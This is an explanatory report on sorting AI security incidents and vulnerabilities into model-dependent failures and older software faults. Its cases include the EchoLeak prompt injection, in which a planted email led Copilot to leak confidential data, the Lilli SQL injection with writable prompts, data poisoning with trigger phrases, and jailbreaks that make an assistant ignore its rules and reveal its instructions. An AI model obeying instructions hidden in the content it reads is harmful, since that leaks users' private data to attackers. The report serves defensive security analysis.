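# Sorting reported AI security incidents into AI-specific failures and older software faults

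## What is being sorted: incidents, vulnerabilities and the records that hold them

The security of an artificial intelligence (AI) product can fail in two ways. The trained model may behave in a way that an attacker can exploit, or that does damage without an attacker. Or the software around the model may contain a kind of fault that programmers knew about long before the product existed, such as an administrator's page that opens without a password. Many reported problems involve both. Two cases from 2025 are near opposite ends of the range.

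PyTorch is a free software library for building and running AI models. It can load a model from a file, and because a doctored file may contain program code, PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that its developers described in the documentation as safe. A researcher found that even in this mode a malicious file could make the computer run an attacker's commands, according to OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. Loading the file is enough to trigger the attack, even if nobody runs the model.

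Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the employee's own emails and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could send the employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in its wording. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions. It could then put confidential material in a web address that the employee's software fetched automatically, which sent the material to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public learned of it. Reddy and Gujral describe the case in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study titled with Aim Labs' name for the flaw.

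### Models, applications and agents

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples. Because programmers don't write the weights, no line of code specifies when an LLM will follow an instruction contained in an email.

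An LLM application is a program around such a model. It combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and sometimes documents found by a search into one text (the prompt), sends this to the model and uses the reply. In an agent, the reply may also be a request to use a tool, such as one that sends a message or changes a database. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

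Nearly everything in that description apart from the model is ordinary software. The code that loads the model file, the login page, the database, the permission checks, the code that displays the reply and the tools that an agent calls are all made of instructions that a developer can read and correct. The Copilot leak also depended on ordinary software. The model followed the planted instructions, but the leak also required a filter to miss one form of link in the reply and a Microsoft web service to fetch an outside address on request.

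Programmers know how to repair one sort of component better than the other. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or search term, is an old fault that they can prevent by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak, is similar in that text that should have been data ends up as an instruction. But an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of natural language, and Reddy and Gujral point out that the strict format checks that work for structured inputs do not carry over to it.

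### Four things to count

A weakness class is a general type of flaw. The glossary of CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Loosely, this means that secrets get out, someone alters data or behaviour, or the system stops working. An exploit is the input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or an attacker succeeded against a real party.

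The PyTorch flaw shows why vulnerabilities, weakness classes, exploits and incidents should be counted separately. It is one vulnerability in one weakness class, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists as CWE-502, the deserialization of untrusted data (deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from stored bytes). At least one exploit exists, the researcher's demonstration. There appear to be no known incidents. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) marks the flaw as absent from KEV, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, although that absence doesn't prove that nobody was ever hit. If a criminal had put a doctored model on a file-sharing site and forty companies had loaded it, there would be forty incidents, but still one vulnerability and one weakness class. A single break-in may also exploit several vulnerabilities.

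EchoLeak is also easy to miscount because it sounds like an incident but is a demonstrated vulnerability. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper presents it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and they write of an attack that caused "concrete data exfiltration". The product and the demonstration were real, but they say there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same assessment, recorded as "Exploitation: none" in the copy of the official record provided by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

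*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader working definition of "incident" that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A total of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the compilers used.

### What one entry stands for

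The CVE programme gives each vulnerability a public identifier so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Organisations with authority to assign identifiers, often the makers of the affected product, write the entries; Microsoft did so for EchoLeak and GitHub for PyTorch. Any count of entries depends on which AI problems qualify and on the programme's rules about where one vulnerability ends and the next begins. Flaws that a developer could fix independently should get separate identifiers. Conditions that produce a vulnerability only in combination should share one, as should two flaws when the assigner is unsure whether they can be fixed independently. Where many products contain the same vulnerable code, a single identifier covers them all. One CVE entry may therefore represent a defect in one company's hosted service or in a library used by thousands of products.

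GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, runs an advisory database that partly overlaps with CVE. Each entry describes either a vulnerability in an open-source project or a piece of deliberately malicious software, such as a package whose name imitates a trusted one. GitHub staff check that some advisories are valid and link them to specific packages. Others are imported automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database without review. A flaw in a closed, hosted product such as Copilot has no package to link to, so a study restricted to reviewed advisories would probably miss EchoLeak, whereas the database is designed to cover cases like PyTorch.

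Overlap between databases can lead to double counting. The PyTorch flaw has a CVE identifier, and OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) lists three aliases for it in other databases, including GitHub's. OpenCVE's page adds a Debian advisory and a European identifier. Anyone who pooled these sources without matching the aliases would count a single mistake in a loading function six times.

CWE entries describe types of flaw rather than individual cases. CWE-502, for example, covers flaws in all kinds of software. EchoLeak's record lists CWE-74, a broad class for injection flaws. An older copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, the Spanish national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, command injection. Neither class indicates that a language model was involved. Severity scores do not help either, since the assigners gave both EchoLeak and the PyTorch flaw 9.3 out of 10, though on different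 versions of the scale.

The AI Incident Database catalogs events involving harm or near harm rather than flaws, and its editors count each event separately from the news articles or court filings that document it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editors record allegations of harm or near harm without adjudicating them. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. Hazards with no event attached are recorded separately as "issues", a category that *Indexing AI Risks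 with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced after a backlog of such reports had built up. EchoLeak looks like an issue under these rules, because Microsoft patched the flaw before any known use.

The editors decide whether to admit an event by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This test is looser than one for AI-specific failure. An "AI system" in the guide may include interfaces, databases, human operators and whole workflows, so an event can pass even if the model did nothing unusual.

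Each entry in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is a cluster of news articles that appear to cover the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies events with AI-related tags, and language models sort them into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. If the individual articles point to a different label than the event's summary did, the monitor uses the label that fits the majority of articles. Articles can join an event for up to four days. Later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a story that returns to the news with a lawsuit or an official inquiry may well be counted twice. The same page puts the monitor's output at around ten entries a day in one place and thirty in another. The monitor may be good enough for tracking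 public attention, but it is incomplete as a count of security failures because most vulnerabilities never make the news.

### Defining an AI security incident

Neither kind of record was designed for events that belong to both, in which someone attacks an AI system and causes harm. A group of researchers, working with practitioners from industry, government and non-profit bodies, has proposed a definition of these events that combines the OECD's list of harms with the standard vocabulary of information security. They define an AI security incident as an event or series of events that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to at least one of the following: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property,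 communities or the environment. They also want people who report incidents to record evidence of an attacker's intent, to confirm that the event was a security matter and not an accident.

Because the definition requires harm, it excludes EchoLeak and the PyTorch flaw, since nobody is known to have suffered from either. It also requires intent, which rules out an agent that wrecks a database without being told to, though the scheme does not yet cover agents in any case. The definition does not restrict the cause. If a criminal had used the PyTorch flaw to steal records from a hospital's diagnostic system, the theft would count as an AI security incident, as would a theft through Copilot, because in both cases an AI system would have lost its confidentiality.

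The proposed reporting form has a more relevant field, which records whether the attack targeted only the model. But EchoLeak would probably get a "no", because the link filter and the web service also played a part, and PyTorch probably would too. A yes-or-no field like this would therefore still group the two cases together.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of 2019 and its successors

Attempts to distinguish AI failures from software failures predate the current generation of AI assistants. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) catalogued machine-learning failures at Microsoft and Harvard in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. They found that software developers and lawyers who were shown a machine-learning failure tended to interpret it as a familiar software attack, such as data theft. The catalogue was partly meant to correct this.

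Its main division is between intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. To show the contrast with traditional software, a further column records whether each of eleven attacks violates the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation. Seven do not. For example, a person who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier misreads it has sent a query like any other user's. The other four do, including tampering with a model while a customer downloads it. Another of the four, "exploit software dependencies", is the use of a conventional flaw such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved stretch of memory) against a machine-learning system, so the AI catalogue included older software faults from the start.

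The PyTorch flaw fits that row well enough. EchoLeak fits less neatly because the access criterion gives different results at the start and end of the attack. Anyone may send an employee an email, so the attacker violates nothing by sending one. But the attack ends with someone obtaining documents they had no right to, which is a traditional violation.

Most later schemes divide the subject differently. Krawczyk and colleagues survey several. MITRE ATLAS arranges attacks on AI by the attacker's tactics and techniques, modelled on an earlier catalogue for conventional systems. The AI Vulnerability Database, a small volunteer collection with forty public vulnerability entries, divides risks into security, ethics and performance, and under security it lists software vulnerabilities alongside poisoned training data. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a US government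 workshop, separates security problems, in which the AI system is the target, from misuse and from accidents. These divisions suit their purposes, but none starts by separating faults in learned behaviour from faults in ordinary code.

### What depends on the answer

This report is about whether a reported problem depended on a model's learned behaviour, an older software fault, or both. The answer affects who needs to know about the problem and what they should do.

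Everyone running PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier needs to know about the vulnerability and decide whether to install version 2.6.0, which fixes it. Copilot's customers had nothing to do about EchoLeak, since Microsoft had already changed its servers. The people with most to learn from EchoLeak are developers building similar assistants at other companies, because Microsoft's fix doesn't protect their products. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison calls it a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and traces the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some way of sending data out. These developers therefore have to decide what their assistants may read and where they may send data.

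The timing of disclosure depends on the classification too. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, sets out the usual reasoning among security specialists: if attackers already know of a vulnerability, its finders can publicise it widely, but if very few people know, the case for secrecy is stronger until the makers have patched the affected systems. The decision also depends on how common the product is and whether other products share its components. This reasoning works tolerably well for a faulty loading function, which has a known set of users and can be fixed with a new release. It is much harder to apply to a behaviour shared by models from many companies, because no single patch makes disclosure safe.

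## Five meanings of "AI-specific"

Many companies that sell AI products publish rules for outsiders who want to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studies these policies and draws from them 140 vulnerabilities that it classes as AI-specific. Nearly a quarter belong to a group in which attackers often use conventional flaws in a new setting. For example, LangChain, which makes tools for building LLM applications, mentions flaws in model file formats. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) would class a typical flaw of that kind as conventional, because its main category requires an LLM to take part in the exploit.

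Both usages are reasonable. Krawczyk and colleagues note that there is still no widely accepted standard for categorising AI weaknesses, and without one "AI-specific" has at least five meanings. These concern the affected product, the thing harmed, the cause, the type of weakness and the remedy.

### The criteria

Under the *product criterion*, a problem is AI-specific if it affects an AI product, meaning one whose main purpose is to build, run or give access to a trained model. Anyone who knows the product's name can apply this criterion, which is probably why it is so common. Ma and colleagues observe that compilers of earlier datasets often chose vulnerabilities by the affected project or component. But which products count depends on how AI is defined. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) starts from the OECD's definition of an AI system as one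 that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A strict reading of that definition would leave out PyTorch, because a library for building and loading models doesn't infer anything by itself.

Under the *asset criterion*, a problem is AI-specific if someone without permission reads, alters or blocks access to an AI asset: a model's weights, its training data, or the prompts that developers write to direct it. The documents that an assistant looks up to answer a question do not count, because otherwise nearly every file in a company with an assistant would be an AI asset.

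Under the *necessity criterion*, a problem is AI-specific if the harm could not have occurred as it did without a model's learned behaviour. The term "AI-specific failure" has this meaning wherever it appears without a qualifier. Ma and colleagues apply a version of this criterion to software vulnerabilities.

Under the *novelty criterion*, a problem is AI-specific if its weakness class did not exist before machine learning. The CWE list is the obvious place to check. MITRE, which maintains the list, published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* in April 2026 as part of version 4.20. It contains seventeen weaknesses, of which MITRE files four as specific to AI and sixteen as general, with three under both headings. Prompt injection is one of the three, which is odd, because the general heading is meant for weaknesses that are also frequent in products without AI, and a product without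 an LLM can hardly have a flaw in the way it builds prompts for one. The selection is also incomplete. It omits SQL injection and poisoned training data, and MITRE has since released version 5.0 of the list, with sixteen new weaknesses.

Under the *remedy criterion*, a problem is AI-specific if fixing it requires something outside ordinary software engineering, such as retraining a model. Correcting code, checking inputs, restricting access and changing passwords are all ordinary software fixes.

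### Six cases

Three of the cases in the table are real vulnerabilities, found in Hugging Face's Transformers library, McKinsey's assistant Lilli, and Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak). The other three are types of event. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from. For instance, a spammer might report hundreds of advertisements as harmless so that a filter learns to let them through. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot does something its developer trained it to refuse. In the theft, someone uses an employee's password to log in to a general-purpose file store and copies a model's weights.

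"Yes" means the case is AI-specific under the criterion in the column heading. "Partly" means ordinary measures block some routes to the harm but leave the cause in place.

| Case | Product | Asset | Necessity | Novelty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization in Transformers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SQL injection in Lilli | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights stolen with a password | No | Yes | No | No | No |
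| Jailbroken chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data drawn from Copilot by email | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The number of plain "yes" verdicts ranges from five under the product criterion to one under the remedy criterion. The asset and necessity criteria each produce three, but poisoned data is the only case that gets a "yes" under both. Two surveys could therefore both report that half of all cases were AI-specific, even though the cases they counted were mostly different.

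### Older faults in AI products

Transformers is a free library for working with language models and other kinds of model. It included scripts for converting model files from other formats, including that of Trax, another machine-learning library. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) describes CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in the handling of Trax model files. As with the PyTorch flaw, the cause was unsafe deserialization. An attacker could run commands with the user's permissions, but only if the user opened a doctored file or visited a malicious page.

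Only the product makes this case AI-specific. The attack harms the user's computer, and the attacker doesn't need to touch the victim's weights or prompts. Ma and colleagues point out that the exploit runs while the file loads, before the model has processed any input or produced any output. They also note that researchers had studied this class of weakness extensively before LLMs appeared. A doctored spreadsheet would work the same way in a spreadsheet program with the same fault.

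The remedy was also ordinary, though slow to arrive. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for vulnerabilities, reported the flaw in September 2024. The vendor rejected the report a month later, and the programme published its advisory in November without a fix. According to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package, versions [,4.48.0)* (2024), the maintainers thought it unrealistic that an attacker would get somebody to convert a malicious file with an accessory script, and a fix would have meant removing the scripts altogether. From version 4.48.0 they left the scripts out of the installable package but kept them in the source code. The disagreement was about how likely the attack was, which could be judged without understanding trained models.

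Lilli is harder to classify. McKinsey, a consulting firm, built it for more than 43,000 employees, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. In February 2026 CodeWall, a security company, attacked the system with its own automated hacking tool, which had no password or inside knowledge. CodeWall's account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, also advertises this kind of testing, but it is specific about the fault.

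Lilli's software had more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these stored users' search queries in a database. Each request contained named fields. The programmers had correctly kept the contents of the fields separate from the database command, but they had pasted the field names straight into the command, so an attacker could put database instructions in a name. CodeWall says this gave it access to 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey closed the open endpoints the day after CodeWall reported them. In a response summarised by ig.technology, the firm said that an investigation with an outside forensics company had found no evidence that client data had been compromised, and that the underlying files were stored separately and never at risk.

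Up to this point the case resembles the one in Transformers. But the same database held Lilli's prompts, and the injection allowed writing as well as reading. CodeWall counted 95 configurations for 12 types of model, and argues that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single database command. This makes the case AI-specific by the asset criterion. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, said in a comment quoted by The Stack that the flaw "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", but he also singled out the writable prompts, which would have let an attacker silently change how Lilli answered every employee.

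The two halves of that comment are compatible because they concern different harms. Reading the chat messages did not require the model. If an attacker had rewritten the prompts and consultants had received bad financial advice as a result, that harm would have depended on the model following its new instructions, and the necessity verdict would change to "yes". CodeWall says such tampering was possible but does not report doing it, so the verdicts in the table cover only the access it demonstrated. They also don't depend on CodeWall's attacker being an AI agent, since all five criteria concern the system under attack.

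### Stolen weights, jailbreaks and the Copilot leak

The theft of weights is the reverse of the Transformers case. Only the thing stolen has to do with AI. The file store is an ordinary product, a stolen password is an ordinary means of entry, and the company can respond by cancelling the password and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An attacker could instead approximate the model through model extraction, which involves sending it many questions and training a copy on the answers. The loss might be similar, but the attacker would be using the model's learned behaviour, so the necessity verdict would be "yes".

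The asset criterion can also exclude jailbreaks, which most people would consider a clear example of an AI problem. A jailbreak may leave the weights, training data and prompts unchanged, with the harm lying in what the chatbot produces. The criterion does include jailbreaks that expose a prompt. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists, for example, a 2026 vulnerability in which attackers could tell an assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its internal instructions.

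The Copilot leak also gets a "no" for assets, because the attacker was after emails and documents. Its novelty is harder to judge. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a new type of AI-specific exploit, while Microsoft's description in the official record, as GCVE reproduces it, is "AI command injection", filed under the general injection class. Both descriptions are defensible because the CWE list is a tree. According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, prompt injection has its own new entry, which is a child of the older entry for command injection.

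This is a general weakness of the novelty criterion, because describing a new problem more abstractly can usually make it match an old one. For example, MITRE lists "excessive agency", an AI security term for a system with more power to act than its task requires, as another name for running a program with unnecessary privileges. The verdicts for jailbreaks and poisoned data seem safer, since it is hard to describe either without mentioning training, but someone determined to call poisoning an old problem could still classify it as a failure to check where data came from.

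Judged by its remedy, the Copilot leak falls between an AI-specific failure and an older software fault. Microsoft already had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, and the email got past it. Ordinary engineering would have prevented this leak, through a stricter filter on links and a shorter list of web addresses from which Copilot's replies could load images. But those fixes would not have stopped the model from obeying the next planted email, which might have leaked data by another route.

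### Poisoned data and the development fault

Poisoned training data is the only case with no "no" in its row, and its "partly" is close to a "yes". A company can use ordinary access control to restrict who edits its own dataset, but this does little for text collected from the public web. After training, the effect of the poison is spread through the weights, so there is no faulty line of code to delete. The threat extends beyond laboratories, as Bieringer and colleagues include search engine poisoning and the poisoning of LLMs in their examples of reported attacks.

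Poisoning is a development fault, although "development fault" may suggest only the mistakes that programmers make while building a system. The term has an exact meaning in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the 2004 paper in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary for everything that can go wrong with a computer system. In their classification, a failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. If a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, the omission is the fault, the overwritten memory is the error, and the crash that users see is the failure.

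Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints: whether the fault arises during development or use, whether it originates inside or outside the system, whether nature or a person caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, whether the person meant harm, whether the action was deliberate, whether incompetence was to blame, and whether the fault is permanent or temporary. Two options for each viewpoint would give 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely.

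A development fault is any fault that arises during development, which runs from the first concept to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests. Avižienis and colleagues include sabotage, such as Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) and trapdoors (hidden ways around access controls). They also treat maintenance as development, so a bad update counts even if the product has been in use for years.

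Most attacks involve two faults under this scheme. The attacker's exploit is an interaction fault, which comes from outside while the system is in use. It usually succeeds only because the system already had a vulnerability, an internal fault that typically dates from development. In the Lilli case, CodeWall's request was the interaction fault, and the code that pasted field names into a database command was the development fault.

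Data poisoning easily fits the definition of a development fault, because the attacker introduces the fault before the system enters service and it stays there. A model that has learned to misbehave whenever it meets a secret phrase is much like a program with a trapdoor. The definition only has to be extended from code to data, which software engineers had done by 2019. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) points out that a neural network can misbehave because of a fault from the training phase, such as an unrepresentative training set, even when the code that builds it is free of bugs. Poisoning is deliberate, unlike the faults in that example, but it enters at the same stage.

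"Development fault" describes when a problem arose, and "AI-specific" describes what it depended on. All four combinations occur. Among development faults, poisoned data is AI-specific and the Transformers flaw is not. Among interaction faults, a jailbreaking message is AI-specific because it works through the model's behaviour, and a thief's login is not. A survey that offered "AI-specific" and "development fault" as alternatives would have to count poisoning twice or assign it arbitrarily. A form with separate fields avoids this. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a proposed taxonomy that records both where in an AI system's life a vulnerability occurs and which qualities it affects, such as accuracy or fairness.

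The phases blur for a system that keeps learning. If a company retrains its spam filter every month and a spammer has contaminated the latest batch of reports, the retraining is maintenance and the fault is a development fault. If the filter adjusts itself after every message, the contaminated data arrives through normal use and the fault looks more like an interaction fault. The 2004 scheme offers no obvious way to settle this, but the distinction hardly matters for the necessity criterion, under which both faults are AI-specific.

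The scheme is also useful for EchoLeak. Avižienis and colleagues include deliberate development faults without malice, where developers accept a weakness for performance, convenience or cost and recognise the mistake only after something goes wrong. Letting an assistant read both a stranger's email and the company's private documents was roughly this sort of decision. Reddy and Gujral stress that the attack exploited Copilot's normal helpful behaviour of gathering and summarising information.

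### Matching the criterion to the purpose

The remedy criterion is the most useful for assigning a repair team. Web developers could fix Lilli without help from the people who train models, but fixing a jailbreak requires those people. "Partly" is a useful verdict here because it means that two teams have work to do, as with the Copilot leak. However, somebody has to understand the problem before applying this criterion. When a report first comes in, the product criterion is good enough to get it to the right company.

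The company may still not want the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that vendors' disclosure policies treated vulnerabilities of the model itself, such as data poisoning and model extraction, as eligible in over 80% of cases. The policies were less consistent about problems with features such as content generation and dialogue. Someone who reports misuse of a feature may therefore find that no team is responsible for it, whichever criterion for "AI-specific" the company uses.

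Defenders need the necessity criterion to choose a control, meaning a measure that prevents an attack or limits the damage. Restricting what the model reads or what it may do with its output can help only if the harm required the model's behaviour. No prompt filter would have protected Lilli, because the attacker didn't need to interact with the model. Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools for LLM applications, therefore recommends that teams check for ordinary software faults, such as routes that bypass the login and database code that uses field names without checking them.

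The asset criterion covers how companies protect their prompts, which the necessity criterion misses. CodeWall argues that companies rarely give prompts access controls, a version history or checks against tampering. It offers no figures and has an interest in making the claim, but Lilli is at least one example. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* adds that keeping prompts in an ordinary database lets attackers use a familiar flaw to manipulate the assistant. Storing Lilli's prompts where the web application could not change them would have limited the damage from this injection and any others not yet found.

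Research money should go where nobody has an adequate remedy, and the novelty of a weakness class is mostly a poor guide to where that is. One of MITRE's four AI-specific weaknesses is running a generative model with insecure settings that produce too many erroneous outputs. The class is new, but a developer may be able to fix an instance by changing a number. Prompt injection descends from command injection, but the old fix of strictly separating commands from data is not available. Novelty matters more to people who maintain lists and write training courses, since they need to know whether the existing material covers a problem. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises people who assign labels to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that happens to appear in AI software. It also notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to tell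 from the weaknesses underneath them.

Lawmakers need a criterion that people can apply early and from the outside. Bieringer and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires reports on serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and a code of practice under which providers of general-purpose AI are to report details such as the affected models and root causes. An investigation has to establish the root cause, so if the duty to report applied only where the model's behaviour was necessary for the harm, a company would have to finish investigating before it knew whether it had to report. It would also have a motive to attribute the harm to an ordinary bug.

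The product criterion avoids that problem, but it misses the theft of weights from an ordinary file store. A reporting law should therefore cover both AI products and AI assets. Bieringer and colleagues' proposed definition of an AI security incident comes close, because stealing weights compromises an AI system's confidentiality and may well breach intellectual property rights, one of the harms they list. Novelty would be the worst basis for a statute, because the law's scope could change whenever MITRE reorganised its list.

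## Would the exploit work without the model? The necessity test

Applying the necessity criterion to a software flaw means working out how an attack on it would proceed and whether a model would have to do anything for it to work. In a May 2026 study, since revised, Ma and colleagues made this into a procedure and used it to sort flaws in open-source AI software.

### Tracing the attacker's input

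Security analysts usually describe an exploit as a chain. It starts with input the attacker controls, continues through the program's logic and ends at a sink. A sink is an operation, such as running a command or writing a file, that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input.

The study's annotators follow this chain in three steps. First, they find the attacker's entry point and decide whether the flaw relates to LLMs. Next, they reconstruct the path from the entry point to the sink, noting how the attacker's input, the model's output, any tool calls and the application's logic affect one another. Last, they decide whether the attack needs an LLM to act somewhere on that path.

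If the exploit depends on the LLM doing something, they call the flaw an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability, which they define as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". If the flaw is in software that includes an LLM but an attacker can exploit it without the LLM doing anything, they call it an "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability. The unsafe deserialization in Transformers is an example. So is a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many companies' models, where an attacker could choose the destination of a network request by setting a parameter.

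"Action" covers three kinds of participation. The model may generate something that another component executes, such as program code, a database query or a shell command. It may make a decision, such as choosing a tool or filling in the details of a tool call. Or another component may display, parse or evaluate the model's output unsafely. A break-in through the login page that doesn't involve the model does not count as action by the model.

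Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues describe an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one whose exploitation *must* involve an LLM, which is slightly stricter than their formal definition. Suppose an application runs code that its model writes, but also has an unprotected page where anyone can submit code directly. An attack through the model would be triggered by the model's action, but the attacker could have used the page instead. It is probably tidiest to treat the two routes as separate vulnerabilities and judge each on its own, since the developers could close either one without closing the other.

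### A calculator and an upload page

LLMs make mistakes in arithmetic, so LangChain offered a component, LLMMathChain, that had the model turn a question into a short Python program and then ran the program to get the answer. Up to version 0.0.131, it ran the program with exec, a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an attacker could use prompt injection to run code of their choosing.

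The entry point here is the question, and the sink is exec. The attacker cannot write to exec directly and can only word the question so that the model produces harmful code instead of a sum. The exploit therefore requires the model, which makes the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. The test applies to the software as its developers built it, so it does not matter that an attacker could have typed Python if the program had sent the question straight to exec.

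Open WebUI is a free web interface for language models. Version 0.3.8 accepted uploads of model files and chose where to save each one by adding the file's name to a folder's name. *Remote Code Execution due to Arbitrary File Write in open-webui/open-webui* (CVE Program, 2025) explains that Open WebUI did not check the file's name. An attacker could include characters that mean "go up a folder", a technique called path traversal, to save the file elsewhere and overwrite parts of the system, which might eventually let them run commands.

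In this case the entry point is a file name and the sink is the operation that writes the file. No model reads the name or produces anything. The address contains the word "models", and the uploaded file would normally be a model, but a photo-sharing site with the same code would have the same fault, so this is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

Flaws in the same weakness class can get different verdicts. In the Lilli case, CodeWall's text went into a database command without passing through a model. Ma and colleagues discuss a flaw in LlamaIndex, another toolkit for LLM applications, in which an attacker words a chat message so that the model writes a malicious database query, which a tool then runs unchecked. Both are SQL injection, but only the LlamaIndex attack needs a model. Verdicts also differ for request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. LiteLLM's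 version needs no model, whereas NVIDIA reported a version in a LangChain component that has a model compose requests to outside services.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a looser rule. It includes older kinds of flaws whenever integration with an LLM changes the attack's path or impact. SQL injection counts if a model writes the query or if untrusted content from the database ends up in a prompt. Lilli would arguably count too, because of its writable prompts. This rule makes sense for a survey of everything that LLMs have changed, but it is less suitable for counting, since adding a model changes the impact of a great many flaws at least a little.

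### From 2,888 vulnerabilities to 41

Ma and colleagues searched three databases for the names of all 230 open-source components listed as targets on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. They searched only the fields that identify the affected product, to avoid false matches. The searches returned 1,489 records from GitHub's database, 550 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 1,751 from OSV. Nearly a quarter of the records were duplicates, which left 2,888 vulnerabilities.

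Five security researchers, each with more than three years' experience, then labelled every vulnerability independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They worked from descriptions, exploit demonstrations, developer discussions and the code of the fixes. They could not reliably automate this step because the records do not consistently indicate whether a model triggers the flaw.

Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, 2,772 were judged to have nothing to do with LLMs. The number is high because Huntr's targets include general machine-learning frameworks and even more basic computing software. Of the other 116, 41 needed a model to act and 75 did not. Those 41 are about 35% of the LLM-related flaws and 1.4% of the whole collection.

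The researchers divided the 41 according to what happens to the model's output or decision:

| Category | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | The application runs code that the model wrote | 20 |
| Generated queries | A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 |
| Agent or tool actions | The model selects a tool, or supplies its arguments, for a privileged action | 7 |
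| Rendering | The application displays the model's output unsafely, for example as part of a web page | 4 |
| Parsing or dispatch | A program that interprets the model's output handles it unsafely | 3 |

The math chain belongs in the top row. A very similar flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, received a CVE identifier two years later. An attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression into one field of a query plan, and a data-analysis library would then evaluate the expression.

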